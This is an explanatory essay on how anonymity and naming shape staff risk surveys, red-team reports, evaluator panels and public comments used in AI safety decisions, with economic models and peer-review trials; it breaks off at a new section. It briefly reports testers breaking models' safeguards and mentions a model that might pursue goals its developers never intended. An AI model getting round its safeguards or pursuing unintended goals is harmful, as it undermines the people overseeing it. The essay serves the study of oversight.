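# Anonymity and accountability in the inputs behind AI safety decisions

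## Who is hidden from whom, and which inputs are at issue

People who decide whether an AI model is safe to train, release or regulate depend heavily on information from others, some of whom prefer not to be named. In early 2026, for example, the AI company Anthropic had to judge whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Most of the automated tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. The answers helped the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who rules on such thresholds, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached this one. If it had decided otherwise, it would have had to explain in writing how it was containing the risk from a model that pursues goals its developers never intended, though it chose to write such a report anyway.

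### The four inputs

In an internal risk survey like this one, employees who work with a model say what they think it can do, and the people responsible for safety use the answers to decide which safeguards it needs. These employees know the model better than most outsiders, but the company whose product is at stake pays their salaries. Staff opinion also reaches the decision-maker outside surveys, including in conversation, where employees aren't anonymous to the person they are talking to. For a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described the decision as a qualitative judgment that the officer formed from dealings with employees and from watching how research was going.

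A red-team report is an account by people who tried to make a model or a safeguard fail. For Claude Opus 4.6, more than a dozen virologists, immunologists, synthetic biologists and biosecurity researchers tested whether the model could speed up work on a biological weapon. They generally found it useful for fast, broad research and weak at original ideas. Anthropic's safety staff combined such findings with their own risk modelling and judged that the model stayed below the relevant danger threshold. The public reads a summary in the system card, the developer's report on a model's test results and risks. By the time of Claude Mythos 5.1, later in 2026, Anthropic was asking its experts to score the model on a fixed scale, from 0 for no help beyond a textbook or a simple web search to 4 for the rare insight of a world-leading specialist.

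An evaluator panel combines several people's judgments of a model or a company into one finding. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risk, uses a panel of seven AI researchers and governance experts. The panelists read company documents, outside test results, press reports and companies' replies to a questionnaire, then gave nine AI companies letter grades in areas such as risk assessment and governance. The Institute publishes the grades with recommendations to each company. Nobody has to act on them, so any effect depends on whether the companies, their customers or lawmakers care.

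Public comment has a firmer legal basis. In the United States, an agency that proposes a rule must generally invite the public to submit "data, views, or arguments", and it keeps the submissions in a public online file called a docket. Anyone may comment, including the companies that the rule would bind. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) advises federal agencies on procedure. Its *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021) explains that the agency must consider the relevant material, and that courts have required agencies to show that they answered any comment raising a significant issue. Agency staff are therefore the main readers, though judges may review how they responded. The comments inform the agency's decision on the final text of the rule.

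### Anonymous, confidential, pseudonymous

Anthropic's system card names none of the 16 employees in the Opus 4.6 survey, but the company knew who had said what, since it later asked five of them what they had meant. The survey was therefore confidential rather than anonymous, though people often confuse the two terms.

An input is *anonymous* when nobody, including whoever collects it, can link it to a person. It is *confidential* when the collector knows who gave it but withholds the name from others. It is *pseudonymous* when the author gives it under a lasting invented name, as a forecaster does by posting predictions for years under the same user name. The author can build a track record under that name even though readers never learn who the author is.

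It is easy to confuse anonymous with confidential inside a company. A questionnaire behind a staff login is at best confidential, even if it is labelled "anonymous". Respondents rely on the collector's promise, and on nobody forcing or tricking the collector into breaking it. A truly anonymous form doesn't depend on such a promise, but respondents can still reveal who they are by a turn of phrase or by mentioning a project that only two people work on. Working out who gave an input after the name has been removed is called *re-identification*, and it may be very easy in a group of 16.

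### From whom a name is hidden

Whether an input is anonymous depends on who is reading it, and a speaker may have much more to fear from one reader than from another.

The public is the widest audience, and speakers may worry about hostile attention or about a careful technical remark becoming a headline. The decision-maker is a smaller audience but often a more intimidating one, since this person may approve the speaker's next promotion or contract. *Reputation concerns*, meaning a speaker's interest in how a statement makes them look to those who control their career, mostly apply here. Fellow panel members matter because a junior reviewer who can see a famous colleague's grade may drift towards it. The person or company under judgment has the plainest motive for *retaliation*, meaning harm done to someone because of what they reported or judged.

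These audiences can overlap. In a staff survey, the decision-maker works for the company being judged, so leaving names out of the published report protects employees from journalists but not from their employer. The table compares four examples across the four audiences.

| Input | The public | The decision-maker | Fellow contributors | The company under judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team ratings of Claude Mythos 5.1 | Sees each rating, without a name | Works for the company that recruited the experts | Not specified | Is also the decision-maker |
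| Staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6 | Sees totals, without names | Works for the company, which could trace answers; whether the officer saw names is not specified | Not specified | Is also the decision-maker |
| Seven-member panel grading nine companies | Sees the reviewers' names and their average grades | Anyone who acts on the grades sees what the public sees | Know who is on the panel; access to each other's grades not specified | Sees what the public sees |
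| Comment on a proposed US rule | Sees the name the commenter gave, if the agency posts it | Sees the name, usually without proof that it is genuine | See what the public sees | Sees what the public sees |

Anthropic published the red-team ratings of Mythos 5.1 as a chart in which each dot is one expert's score, with no names. Two of the chemistry experts rated the model on a par with a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Outside readers can see that the experts disagreed sharply but cannot tell whether the dissenter was the most or the least qualified of them, though Anthropic could find out.

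Sometimes the unnamed party is the organisation that supplied the evidence. AI developers give outside testers access to unreleased models, and the testers may then keep the developer's identity secret. According to *How we protect confidential information* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, even within METR only the researchers directly involved in an evaluation know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and everyone refers to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". METR makes up a new codename for each such model, so the codename protects confidentiality but does not build a track record as a pseudonym can.

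The UK's state-run testing body has also hidden developers from the public. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes its testers' attempts to break the safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. Experts needed ten minutes to break the safeguards of one and more than seven hours to break those of the other, labelled only "Model B". The Institute says it meant to show general trends, not to compare particular developers, and the labels don't hinder that. But customers can't tell which company shipped the safeguards that broke in ten minutes, and that company faces no public pressure to improve them. The UK government's factsheet on the same work, *AI Security Institute* (2025), says the findings still inform policy and help companies make decisions about deployment. Developers may share more when they know they won't be named in the published results,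 though neither testing body gives that as its reason.

### The parts of accountability

*Accountability* is the expectation that an author may have to justify an input and may gain or lose by it. It requires that someone can trace the input to its author, that someone can question the author about it, and that the author faces consequences, such as credit for a good warning or blame for a careless one.

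Tracing usually has to come first, because a manager who does not know who wrote an answer cannot contact or reward that person. Pseudonyms make tracing less necessary, since readers can question a user name, and stop trusting it after repeated bad judgments, without learning whose it is.

Other designs keep one part of accountability and drop another. For the *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute publishes the names and backgrounds of all seven reviewers. It says it chose them partly for their lack of conflicts of interest, which any reader can check. But it keeps each reviewer's grades confidential and publishes only averages. The Institute can trace a grade to a reviewer and ask about it, but a company that received an F cannot tell which reviewers were harshest. A reviewer who skimmed the evidence faces no individual public criticism for it, because all seven share whatever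 credit or embarrassment the Index earns. Confidentiality seems sensible for reviewers who may later want research access or funding from the companies they graded, but it removes one reason to grade carefully.

Respondents can also go unquestioned simply because nobody gets round to it. When Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Claude Mythos Preview, it did not hold the clarifying conversations that had followed the Opus 4.6 survey.

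In public comment, much of the burden of justification falls on the agency, which has to answer significant issues and can do so without knowing who raised them. ACUS points out that identity matters most when a commenter claims first-hand knowledge. An argument that a proposed definition is too vague is as good from a stranger as from a professor, but a statement that "I ran these tests and the results were worse than the company reported" is worth very little if the agency cannot confirm that the writer ran any tests.

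### The case for hiding names and the case for giving them

The case for anonymity rests on *candor*, saying what one believes even when it is unwelcome or risky. An engineer who thinks the company's flagship model is too dangerous to release may keep quiet if a manager will know who objected. A red-teamer who hopes for another contract has a reason to soften a bad verdict. If an input can't be traced, nobody can punish whoever gave it, so the decision-maker may hear views that people would otherwise have kept to themselves.

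Those who want names have several independent arguments. People may work harder on a judgment they will have to defend. Names also make follow-up possible. Someone who knows which chemist gave Mythos 5.1 a 0 can ask whether the model failed, refused to answer, or was asked a question the other chemists didn't ask.

Names also reveal conflicts of interest, including those of organisations. On the page for *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR marks each of its model evaluations "Partnership" or "No company involvement" and states that it takes no payment for the work. When METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated research, it disclosed that Anthropic could veto publication of the review. Anthropic did not use that power, but a reader would want to know about it, and the relationship would have been much harder to see if the review had been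 unsigned.

The last argument is that names make it harder for one person to pose as many. The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Management of Public Comments in a Digital Age* (2021) recalls the scene in *Julius Caesar* in which Cassius forges letters "in several hands" so that Brutus will think the citizens of Rome are behind him. Software has made this kind of forgery much easier. US comment sites commonly defend against it by testing whether the sender is human, which ACUS distinguishes from technology that makes commenters prove who they are. The test slows down a program that files thousands of comments, but it does little against a person who files ten under different names.

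Following up with respondents can also make them less candid. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) warned that employees may feel more pressure to give reassuring answers in a conversation than on a form. METR had no reason to think this pressure was strong in the Opus 4.6 survey, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges. The same message from a colleague can clear up a misunderstanding or talk someone out of an honest worry, and the two cases look alike to an outsider.

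### Where the measurements come from

AI companies are a poor place to measure how large these effects are. The groups are small, such as 16 employees in one survey, seven reviewers on a panel, and a dozen or so biologists. Employers and evaluators choose how to handle names for practical reasons, not at random, so a survey with names and one without will differ in other ways too. The correct answer to the question a group was asked may also never become known. Anthropic wrote of Opus 4.6 that a clean ruling was difficult and the margin to the threshold unclear, so there is no known correct answer to compare with the 16 employees' responses.

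Most of the measured evidence therefore comes from fields with more people and clearer outcomes. Scientific journals can randomly assign reviewers to sign their reports or leave them unsigned. Survey researchers can ask similar groups the same sensitive question under different promises of secrecy, or add random error to the recorded answers so that a "yes" doesn't reveal the respondent's true answer. In forecasting, researchers can eventually check who was right. Researchers can also use *natural experiments*, which are events they didn't arrange that change conditions for some people and so allow a comparison. For example, a leak or a court order can attach names to statements that people made expecting to stay anonymous.

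None of these settings closely matches an AI company. A journal reviewer seldom works for the paper's author, but an employee answering a risk survey works for the company being judged and may own shares in it. Employees could easily be more afraid to speak up than peer reviewers are, so even if a trial found that unsigned reviews were only slightly more candid, the gain from anonymity among staff could be larger.

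## What theory predicts when speakers are named or hidden

A short calculation shows how hiding an adviser's name can make a warning more or less useful. Suppose an adviser examines a new AI model for a decision-maker, and both initially think there is a 20% chance that it is dangerous. The adviser then forms a private opinion, which economists call a *signal*, that is right 70% of the time whether the AI model is dangerous or safe. The decision-maker will hold the AI model back if they come to think the chance of danger is above 30%.

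Imagine 100 such AI models, 20 of them dangerous. The signal points to danger for 14 of the 20 dangerous ones and, mistakenly, for 24 of the 80 safe ones. Of the 38 that look dangerous to the adviser, 14 really are, which is about 37%:

0.20 × 0.70 / (0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.30) = 0.14 / 0.38 ≈ 0.37

An honest warning would therefore take the decision-maker past 30% and stop the release.

Now suppose that the adviser's next contract depends on a record of correct calls. Even after a bad signal, the AI model is more likely to be safe (63%) than dangerous, so the adviser says "safe" whatever the signal was. A decision-maker who understands this learns nothing from the report, still puts the chance of danger at 20% and goes ahead with the release.

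If nobody can link the report to the adviser, the career motive disappears and the adviser may as well pass the warning on. But then nobody can reward careful work either. Suppose the adviser skims the test results and accuracy drops to 60%. The signal now points to danger for 12 of the 20 dangerous AI models and for 32 of the 80 safe ones:

0.20 × 0.60 / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.40) = 0.12 / 0.44 ≈ 0.27

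The warning arrives, but it is too weak to change the decision.

Whether the adviser should be named depends on how accurate they would be when named and when anonymous. A warning changes this decision-maker's choice only if the adviser is right more than about 63% of the time. A named adviser gives an honest warning only if they are right at least 80% of the time, because below that level safety remains more likely than danger even after a bad signal. Anonymity therefore helps when the adviser's accuracy would be above 63% if anonymous but below 80% if named. If signing the report makes the adviser careful enough to reach 80%, the named report is honest and more informative than the anonymous one.

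### Experts who want to look well informed

The career half of this example is a simple case of the theory in *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006). "Cheap talk" is the economists' term for statements that cost the speaker nothing to make. In the model, an expert receives a signal and sends a message to an evaluator. The evaluator later sees the truth, compares it with the message and revises their opinion of the expert's ability. The expert doesn't know their own ability and cares only about the evaluator's opinion.

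With two possible states of the world and two possible signals, honest reporting can last only if the prior probability lies between 1 − a and a, where a is the expert's average accuracy. For an expert who is right 70% of the time, the prior must lie between 30% and 70%, so the 20% in the example is too low. Ottaviani and Sørensen also prove the broader result that when signals can take a continuous range of values, full honesty is impossible except in specially balanced cases. In their main examples, experts shade their reports towards what everyone already expects, because an extreme prediction looks like the product of bad information.

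In a companion paper, *Professional advice*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) let signals vary in strength and find that the expert can convey at most two distinct messages. The evaluator may learn which way the evidence points but not how strongly. If the prior favors one side strongly enough, the evaluator doesn't learn even the direction. On this theory, Anthropic's 0 to 4 scale for its biology experts would convey little more than a yes or no if the experts worried mainly about how they looked.

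Consulting more experts does not necessarily help. When they speak in turn, each hears the earlier opinions, and eventually the prevailing opinion is so settled that the next expert repeats it. After that, further experts add no information, though the answer may still be far from certain.

These results rest on assumptions that may not hold in AI safety, including that experts don't know their own ability. Experts who do know it behave differently, because able experts tend to hold more extreme views and so a bold statement can signal talent. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that if the evaluator takes the report as the expert's honest overall estimate, the expert wants to exaggerate. A named red-teamer who is sure of their skill could then overstate the risks they report.

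The theory also assumes that the truth comes out whatever the expert says. A warning that keeps an AI model off the market may prevent anyone from learning whether it was justified, and the employer then has little to check the warning against except their own beliefs. The economist Canice Prendergast modelled that situation in 1993 and found that employees slant their reports towards what they think the employer believes.

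Finally, the theory assumes that experts care only about their reputation. Anonymity removes their reason to mislead but gives them no reason to tell the truth, so the adviser in the opening example must care at least a little about the outcome or about honesty, as real people often do. The theory still has some laboratory support. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani found that participants reported more truthfully when the state of the world was more uncertain, as the models predict.

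### Seeing the choice and seeing the result

A decision-maker can see what an adviser recommends, the results, or both. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) argues that seeing results helps an employer but seeing choices can do harm.

In his example, a manager must pick one of two projects, A or B. Exactly one will succeed, and each is equally likely to. Half of all managers are able. An able manager always recognises the winner when it is A but has to guess when it is B, and a poor manager guesses every time. Managers don't know which kind they are.

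Suppose the employer can see the choice and expects managers to follow their judgment. A manager who picks B when A was the winner must be poor, since an able manager would have recognised A. But picking A when B was the winner reveals nothing about ability, because able and poor managers both guess in that case. Picking A is therefore never worse for a manager's reputation and sometimes much better, so every manager picks A and is right half the time.

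If the employer sees only whether the project succeeded, managers look best by succeeding, so they follow their own judgment and succeed five times in eight. The employer gets better decisions and also learns something about managers' ability, which was impossible when everyone picked A.

Seeing the manager's choice does harm because one choice looks much cleverer than the other. It does no harm if both choices reflect about equally well on the manager and the projects are equally likely to succeed. Prat also found that managers who have some idea of their own ability are less drawn to the clever-looking choice, but his main results still hold. A safety team could apply the idea by having a third party check each adviser's recommendations and report only how often the adviser was right. This is hard when everyone can see how things turned out, because they can then work out what an adviser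 recommended from whether the adviser was right.

The effort half of the opening example draws on older research. According to Prat, Bengt Holmström showed in 1979 that more information about a worker never hurts an employer whose problem is getting that person to work. But effort can also fall when an employer learns more. Holmström later noted that workers have little to prove to an employer who already knows exactly how able they are.

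Prendergast's work on slanted reports describes a trade-off between effort and honesty. Tying a worker's pay to the report encourages effort but also some flattery, while removing that link produces complete honesty and the least possible effort. Anonymity removes the same link. None of this theory predicts how much effort is lost, and the fall from 70% to 60% in the example is an assumption.

### Committees

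Committee members can learn from each other before they decide, so it matters whether outsiders see only the decision, the individual votes, or the discussion as well. Levy (2007, *Decision making in committees*) studied members who each want to appear competent. When outsiders see only the group's decision, they judge every member by it, and members lean towards the option the voting rule already favours. If a reform needs a supermajority, for example, they vote against it more often. Publishing the votes removes this effect, so the committee accepts reforms more often. But Levy also finds that secrecy with the right voting rule may give better decisions than openness.

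Fehrler and Hughes (2016), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, find the opposite in their model, where openness makes a committee less likely to accept reform. Members can also talk before they vote. The committee has two members, and both must vote for change to leave the status quo. Each member is either well informed, with a signal that is always right, or poorly informed, with a signal only somewhat better than a coin toss, and knows which. They take a straw poll, tell each other how well informed they are, and vote. The person they work for then estimates how likely each member is to be well informed, and members care only about that estimate.

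Under *secrecy*, this person sees only the group's decision. Under *mild transparency*, they also see the individual votes, and under full *transparency*, they see the discussion as well.

Secrecy gives the members a shared reputation, so they pool what they know and follow whoever is better informed. Under full transparency, nobody wants to admit to being poorly informed. Changing sides after the straw poll would show that they were, since a well-informed member never needs to change. Two members who disagree in the poll therefore vote differently, even if one of them privately thinks the other is right, and the status quo remains.

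Fehrler and Hughes tested this with 132 students in Zurich. Two voters named the colour of a jar, with blue as the status quo, while a third student observed. Each voter had a one-in-four chance of learning the jar's true colour. Otherwise the voter saw one ball from the jar, in which 11 of the 20 balls matched the jar's colour. Voters earned more when the observer thought they were more likely to be well informed. The table gives the share of wrong group decisions, with the theory's prediction in brackets.

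| What the observer saw | Status quo was right | Change was right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 28% (25%) | 26% (25%) | 27% (25%) |
| Decision and votes | 16% (25%) | 46% (25%) | 31% (25%) |
| Decision, votes and discussion | 16% (11%) | 51% (56%) | 33% (34%) |

Full transparency roughly doubled the errors when the group should have changed course and nearly halved them when it should not have. The overall increase in errors, from 27% to 33%, is much less certain, because each figure has a standard error of about 3 points and a difference of that size could be chance. The experiment is good evidence that transparency changes which mistakes a committee makes, but weaker evidence that it leads to more of them.

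Voters hid their ignorance when an observer could read their messages, as the theory predicted. When the messages were private, nine in ten voters told their partner how well informed they were, and almost nobody lied. With the observer, only half mentioned how well informed they were. Most of those claimed to be well informed, and about half of these claims were false. Still, voters were more honest than the theory predicted, and 31% of the poorly informed changed sides between the poll and the vote, when the theory predicted that none would.

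Theory predicted that under mild transparency, where the observer sees the votes but not the discussion, members would talk as frankly as under secrecy. Instead, 19% of well-informed voters lied in the straw poll. A well-informed voter looks like the better of the two when their partner visibly votes for the wrong colour, which gives them a reason to mislead the partner. A safety panel that publishes its votes but keeps its discussion private may therefore get less frankness than the theory predicts.

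Transparency can still be the better choice. Fehrler and Hughes (2015) argued in an earlier version of the paper, *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, that transparency benefits someone who is very worried about leaving the status quo by mistake, because it stops the committee from agreeing on a change. Given the predicted error rates in the table, transparency is better when a correct decision to stay is worth more than about 2.2 times as much as a correct decision to change.

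For an AI company, the effect of publishing a committee's votes and discussion depends on what happens when the committee can't agree. If the AI model then stays unreleased, publishing them makes a mistaken release less likely. If the model is released unless everyone objects, publishing them makes it harder to stop a dangerous release.

The prediction also reverses if members don't know how well informed they are, because they then have no weakness to hide. Fehrler and Hughes note that transparency does at least as well as secrecy in such a model. Like Prat and Levy, they leave out effort, so their model can't show whether members would prepare better if they had to answer for their votes.

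### When the response gives the speaker away

Hiding a speaker's name from the person they accuse may not be enough to prevent retaliation. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, explain why with a model in which a manager may be misbehaving, a subordinate knows whether this is so, and a head office can investigate. The manager never sees what the subordinate reported but does see whether an investigation begins.

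If the head office investigates only after a complaint, an investigation proves that the subordinate complained. The manager can therefore threaten to punish the subordinate severely if an investigation begins. The subordinate stays silent, so no investigation begins and the manager never has to carry out the threat.

The solution is to investigate sometimes even when no one has complained. The subordinate can then say that an investigation was routine, and a manager who wants the threat to work has to carry it out even after routine investigations, which is a burden on the manager. An investigation reveals more about who spoke when the ratio of its probability after a complaint to its probability without one is higher.

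A head office can lower the ratio by investigating more unaccused managers or fewer accused ones. The best policy in the model does both. With Chassang and Padró i Miquel's illustrative payoffs, their formulas imply investigating half of the accused managers and about 5% of the others. Following up every complaint at the same ratio would mean investigating about 10% of the others, and these investigations are costly.

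Chassang and Padró i Miquel point to a suggestive case, the British panel that checks companies' accounts. Until 2004 the panel acted only on complaints and received about four a year. It then began to examine many companies whether or not anyone had complained, and complaints rose to about 50 a year. An auditor who reported a client could now plausibly say that the check was routine. But they call this an anecdote and accept that other explanations are possible.

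They also show that the number of complaints under a single fixed policy is compatible with any amount of wrongdoing, so a staff survey that turns up few complaints may mean that all is well or that the threats are working. The head office can learn more by changing its policy. If it raises both investigation rates in proportion, keeping their ratio the same, people's reasons to speak or stay silent change only if the manager's behaviour does. Any change in complaints then gives a minimum for how much wrongdoing has fallen. They advise the head office to blur its response until people start complaining, and only then to investigate more.

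The model assumes that the head office can commit in advance to a blurred policy, that the manager can make believable threats, and that the subordinate would rather have told the truth if an investigation is coming anyway. But some subordinates may want to hurt an honest manager, and the cover that protects whistleblowers also protects them. Random investigations can also harm honest managers, which gives managers less reason to be honest.

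In *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019), heavier punishment makes a single witness's report more informative, but it can have the opposite effect when there are several possible accusers. The paper models a boss whom a judge will convict only if the accusations make guilt likely enough. If conviction takes two accusers, a calculating boss abuses at most one person. That person expects to be the only accuser and to suffer retaliation when the accusation fails, so speaking up looks pointless. As the punishment gets heavier, the boss becomes more careful and the accusations reveal less. The remedies they consider include a lighter punishment and judging each accusation separately.

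### Hard garbling

A company that deliberately ignored half of its complaints would seem to be protecting the guilty. Chassang and Padró i Miquel therefore suggest adding the noise earlier, when the survey records the answers. In *hard garbling*, software keeps every "yes" and changes a random share of "no" answers to "yes". A recorded "yes" then doesn't prove what the person said, and the company can act on every recorded "yes".

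Let p be the true share of people who answer "yes" and g the chance that the software changes a "no". The recorded share R consists of the real "yes" answers plus the changed ones:

R = p + (1 − p)g

Since the company chose g, it can work backwards to p:

p = (R − g) / (1 − g)

Suppose 5% of staff believe an AI model is dangerous and say so, and that g, the chance that the software records a "no" as a "yes", is 20%. The software then records 5% + 0.95 × 20% = 24% of answers as "yes". Only 5 of every 24 recorded "yes" answers are real (about 21%), so a manager who got hold of the records and treated a "yes" as a real accusation would be wrong about four times in five. The company can still recover the true share, since (0.24 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.05.

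This makes the estimate less precise. If the software handles each answer independently, the standard error is √(R(1 − R)/n) / (1 − g), where n is the number of respondents. The table shows the effect when the true share is 5%.

| Garbling rate | Recorded "yes" | Share of these that are real | Standard error, 200 people | Standard error, 16 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 100% | 1.5 points | 5 points |
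| 20% | 24% | 21% | 4 points | 13 points |
| 40% | 43% | 12% | 6 points | 21 points |

The company gets a usable estimate with 200 respondents but not with 16, the size of Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6. With 16, the standard error would be 13 percentage points, so an estimate of 5% could come from a team with no worries or from one in which a quarter of the members are alarmed.

*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2022), which tested this scheme among garment workers in Bangladesh, gives two reasons why people would speak more freely under it. A recorded "yes" is weaker evidence against the person who answered, so it should bring less punishment. Answering "no" is also no longer completely safe, because the software may turn it into a "yes". Both reasons depend on people knowing about the noise, including the manager, who might otherwise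 punish everyone with a recorded "yes".

The surveyor can recover some precision by fixing the number of changes in advance, which Boudreau and colleagues call *blocked* garbling. Among 200 people, the software would pick exactly 40 at random and record "yes" for all of them. The surveyor would then be uncertain only about how many of the 40 had already said "yes". If ten of the 200 people said "yes", the error from garbling alone would be about 0.8 percentage points by their formulas, compared with 3.4 when the software decides independently for each person.

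Blocking also guards against the risk that garbling changes no answers in a small group. Safely Report's *Garbling*, a guide to survey software that uses the method, warns that independent garbling carries this risk in small surveys. With 16 people and a 20% garbling rate, it would happen about 3% of the time.

But blocked garbling gives respondents less protection if the records leak. Suppose the software marks exactly four people out of 16 and the records show five "yes" answers. A manager who knows the design can conclude that at least one of those five people really said "yes".

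The noise can also make a warning too weak to be useful. Assume that the adviser who is right 70% of the time had kept quiet for fear of punishment. If the software turns 20% of "safe" reports into "dangerous", the decision-maker will see a warning for 76% of dangerous AI models and 44% of safe ones. A recorded warning then raises the chance of danger from 20% to just over 30%, which is barely enough to act on. At a garbling rate above about 21%, it would not be enough. The scheme also works only for yes-or-no questions, and nobody can ask the author of a recorded "yes" for their reasons without first finding out whether they really said it.

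### Why respondents may not add the noise themselves

The statistician Stanley Warner proposed a gentler method, *randomised response*, in 1965. In one version, each respondent privately rolls a die. They answer a harmless question, such as whether the sky is blue, if they roll a 1 or 2, and the sensitive question otherwise. The surveyor hears "yes" or "no" but doesn't know which question was answered. If 5% of people have something to report and everyone follows the rules, about 37% will say "yes", and only about 14% of those will have something to report.

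Randomised response only works if people follow the rules, though, and nobody can check the die. A "yes" is always more suspicious than a "no", so someone with nothing to report who rolls a 1 has no selfish reason to say "yes". If such people say "no" instead, the only "yes" answers left come from people with something to report. Those people lose their cover, so they will say "yes" only if they would have done so when asked directly. Chassang and Zehnder (2024), in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, conclude that for purely strategic respondents randomised response is equivalent to asking directly. Hard garbling avoids the problem because respondents can't undo what the software does.

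This prediction depends on people having no qualms about breaking the rules. If they dislike lying, some will say "yes" when the die tells them to, and their answers will protect others who say "yes". Blume, Lai and Lim (2013), in *Eliciting Private Information with Noise*, analysed randomised response as a game and tested it in a laboratory. They predicted that people would answer more truthfully with the randomisation than without it, and the participants did. In Chassang and Zehnder's experiments, the method did better than their theory predicted. It is most likely to fail where people could lose their jobs for saying "yes", because a mild dislike of lying is then least likely to outweigh the risk.

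## Randomised trials of signed and anonymous peer review

Theory doesn't settle how much candor people gain, and how much effort they lose, when their names stay hidden. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly in scientific peer review, where an editor asks a few specialists to judge a paper before deciding whether to publish it. Peer review resembles an AI safety review in that the judgment takes expertise, the authors have a lot at stake, and they may later judge the reviewer's own papers or grant applications. Journals also handle enough papers to choose at random which reviewers to name, so the named and unnamed groups should otherwise differ only by chance.

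Some journals also hide authors' names from reviewers, to stop reviewers from favouring famous people. That practice has its own trials and has little bearing on whether a reviewer speaks frankly, so this section focuses on whether anyone learns the reviewer's name.

Journals call reviewers anonymous if the authors never learn who they are. But the editor who picks them knows their names, so their reviews are confidential rather than anonymous. The trials therefore compare reviewers identified to authors, colleagues or the public with reviewers known only to the editor.

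### Do named reviewers write better reports?

In 1998, Godlee and two colleagues took a paper that the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, had already accepted and added eight weaknesses to it. They sent it to 420 reviewers, asked some to sign their reports and others not to, and counted how many of the weaknesses each reviewer commented on.

The 221 reviewers who replied found about two of the eight weaknesses on average. Those who signed found 1.7 if they couldn't see the authors' names and 1.8 if they could, while those who didn't sign found 2.1 and 1.9. Differences this small could easily be chance, so signing did not measurably help reviewers find errors.

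In a separate series of trials, the *BMJ* revealed reviewers' names to wider and wider audiences. Its researchers scored each review from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent) on seven items, such as whether the reviewer discussed the paper's methods, gave evidence for criticisms and made constructive suggestions. The average of the seven scores was the review's quality score. In the later trials, the researchers decided beforehand that a difference of less than 0.4 points would not matter to an editor.

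van Rooyen, Godlee and Evans (1998) began with 527 manuscripts and told some reviewers' names only to the other reviewer of the same paper. Reviews by these reviewers scored 2.96, against 2.82 when the names stayed hidden. The gap was probably real but too small to matter to an editor.

*Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations* (van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues, 1999) tested whether naming reviewers to authors affects the quality of their reviews. Each of 125 papers went to two reviewers, one of whom was chosen at random to be named to the authors. Editors who didn't know which was which gave the named reviewers' reviews an average quality score of 3.09 and the others 3.06. The 95% confidence interval excludes a difference of more than about 0.2 points in either direction. The two groups also spent similar amounts of time on their reviews.

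Van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans (2010) tested the last audience, the public, in *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers that their signed reviews might...*. They told half of their reviewers that the journal might put their signed reports online. The other half also signed, but only the paper's authors would see their reports. Across 471 papers, the editors' quality scores for the two groups differed by just 0.04 points. Reviewers whose reports might go online spent 182 minutes on a review, compared with 157 for the others.

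A trial at the *British Journal of Psychiatry*, published in 2000, produced the result most favourable to signing. Its 245 reviewers agreed to let a lottery decide, for each review, whether the paper's authors would learn their name. Signed reviews scored 3.35 and unsigned ones 3.14, a difference only about half as large as the researchers had said would matter to an editor. Signed reviews were also more courteous, and reviewers reported spending about 24 minutes longer on them, though many didn't report their time.

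The journal of the Danish Medical Association ran a similar trial in a much smaller professional community, where reviewers may be more likely to know the authors. Each paper had one named and one unnamed reviewer, and the researchers obtained complete data for 182 papers. The average quality scores, 3.34 and 3.28, did not differ detectably. Authors preferred the named reviewer's report by 55% to 36%, but they already knew whether their papers had been accepted, and the unnamed reviewers had been harsher.

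| Trial | Who would learn the name | Result, named v. unnamed | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee, 1998 | Authors | 1.7 and 1.8 weaknesses found v. 2.1 and 1.9, out of 8 | Not given |
| van Rooyen and colleagues, 1998 | The other reviewer | Quality 2.96 v. 2.82 | No significant difference |
| van Rooyen and colleagues, 1999 | Authors | Quality 3.09 v. 3.06 | Similar |
| *British Journal of Psychiatry*, 2000 | Authors | Quality 3.35 v. 3.14 | 2.05 v. 1.65 hours |
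| van Rooyen and colleagues, 2010 | The public (both groups signed for authors) | Quality 0.04 points apart | 182 v. 157 minutes |
| Danish Medical Association, 2012 | Authors | Quality 0.06 points apart | Not given |

Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues pooled the evidence in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review of biomedical journals* (2016). They added a small Indian trial that revealed names to the other reviewer, and left out the online-posting trial because both of its groups had signed. Naming reviewers raised the quality of reports by 0.14 standard deviations (95% interval 0.05 to 0.24), or roughly 0.1 points on the five-point scale. That is a quarter of the difference that the *BMJ* researchers thought would matter. The pooled estimate for time was too imprecise to show whether named reviewers worked longer.

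All this evidence is fairly old. Even the Danish trial, published in 2012, used papers submitted in 2004. In *Lack of experimentation has stalled the debate on open peer review*, Ross-Hellauer and Horbach (2024) describe their review of 52 studies from 2017 to 2022, which found little experimentation and very little evidence on whether naming reviewers improves published papers. In *Open science, closed peer review?*, Charness, Dreber and colleagues (2026) call the evidence mixed, and the Danish trial is the newest randomised trial they cite on how naming reviewers affects the quality of their reports.

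### Gentler verdicts

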